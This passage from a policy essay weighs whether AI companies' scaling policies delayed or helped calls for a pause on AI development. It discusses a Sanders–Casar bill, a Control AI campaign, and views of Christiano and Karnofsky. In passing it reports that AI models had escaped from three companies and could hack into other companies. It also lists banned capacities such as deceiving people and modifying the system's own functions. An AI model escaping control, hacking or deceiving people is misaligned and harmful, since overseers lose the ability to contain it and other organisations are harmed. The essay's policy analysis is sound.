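Requests from inside the industry may have mattered too. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had called on the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to Axios. Sanders cited a similar appeal against their employers, writing that the companies' own top scientists wanted a "pause button". At least one senator, then, repeated the request when people in the companies made it, which gives some support to the indirect form of the preemption charge, that scaling policies mattered because they discouraged experts from asking for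 a halt. But these people asked after models had escaped, so they had evidence that a similar appeal in 2023 would have lacked.

### A delay of two or three years

Critics can accept all this and still argue that scaling policies delayed the demand for a pause, even if they didn't stop it. Almost exactly three years passed between Anthropic's first policy and the day the Sanders–Casar bill was unveiled. If training should have stopped before models could hack into other companies, a delay that long could have made a pause too late to be useful.

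Control AI's results are the best evidence for this argument. If three people without contacts could recruit 125 parliamentarians from December 2024 onwards, a similar team might have done the same from the autumn of 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety. Many people who could have funded or joined that team were promoting scaling policies instead.

But a team of three costs little, and Control AI already existed in October 2023. Scaling policies probably did not use up so much money and talent that nobody could have started such a campaign earlier. They may have reduced the desire to start one by leading funders to see company commitments as a better use of effort. Even then, in Britain they would mainly have delayed a campaign for binding regulation, since that is what the 125 signed in support of.

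The case for a delay is weaker in the United States. In 2023 Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a global pause seemed unlikely "without much clearer evidence of serious risk". Sanders acted when such evidence appeared, and no company policy had kept it from him. Critics can still argue that three years of hearings and draft bills would have left Congress readier to respond. Nobody can test that, but even after models had escaped from three companies, the demand for a pause in Congress reached only the third step. It is hard to believe that it would have gone further in 2023 or 2024, when its supporters had a weaker case.

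### Promises on the record

Defenders of scaling policies can cite the same letter as evidence that the promises helped the pause movement. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026) noted that Sanders had used the companies' own words. His office said the bill "holds these frontier labs to their words". This is the stepping-stone effect applied to a halt, whereas the laws in California and New York had taken only transparency requirements from the policies. Karnofsky had hoped governments would use the policies in much this way, as a "floor" for regulation, if political will proved strong.

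The bill also bans what Casar called "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify the system's own functions. Several of these resemble dangers for which companies had set thresholds in their scaling policies. The policies may have helped make such a list seem reasonable, although scientists had been warning about the same dangers independently.

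It is less clear how much the promises influenced Sanders. He had already proposed a moratorium on data centres in March, and his letter gave ample reason for a pause without them. The promises let him present a pause as something the companies had already agreed to in principle, which made his demand harder to dismiss as extreme. But the companies had promised to stop only if they judged a model too dangerous, whereas his bill would make them stop first and leave that judgement to a regulator.
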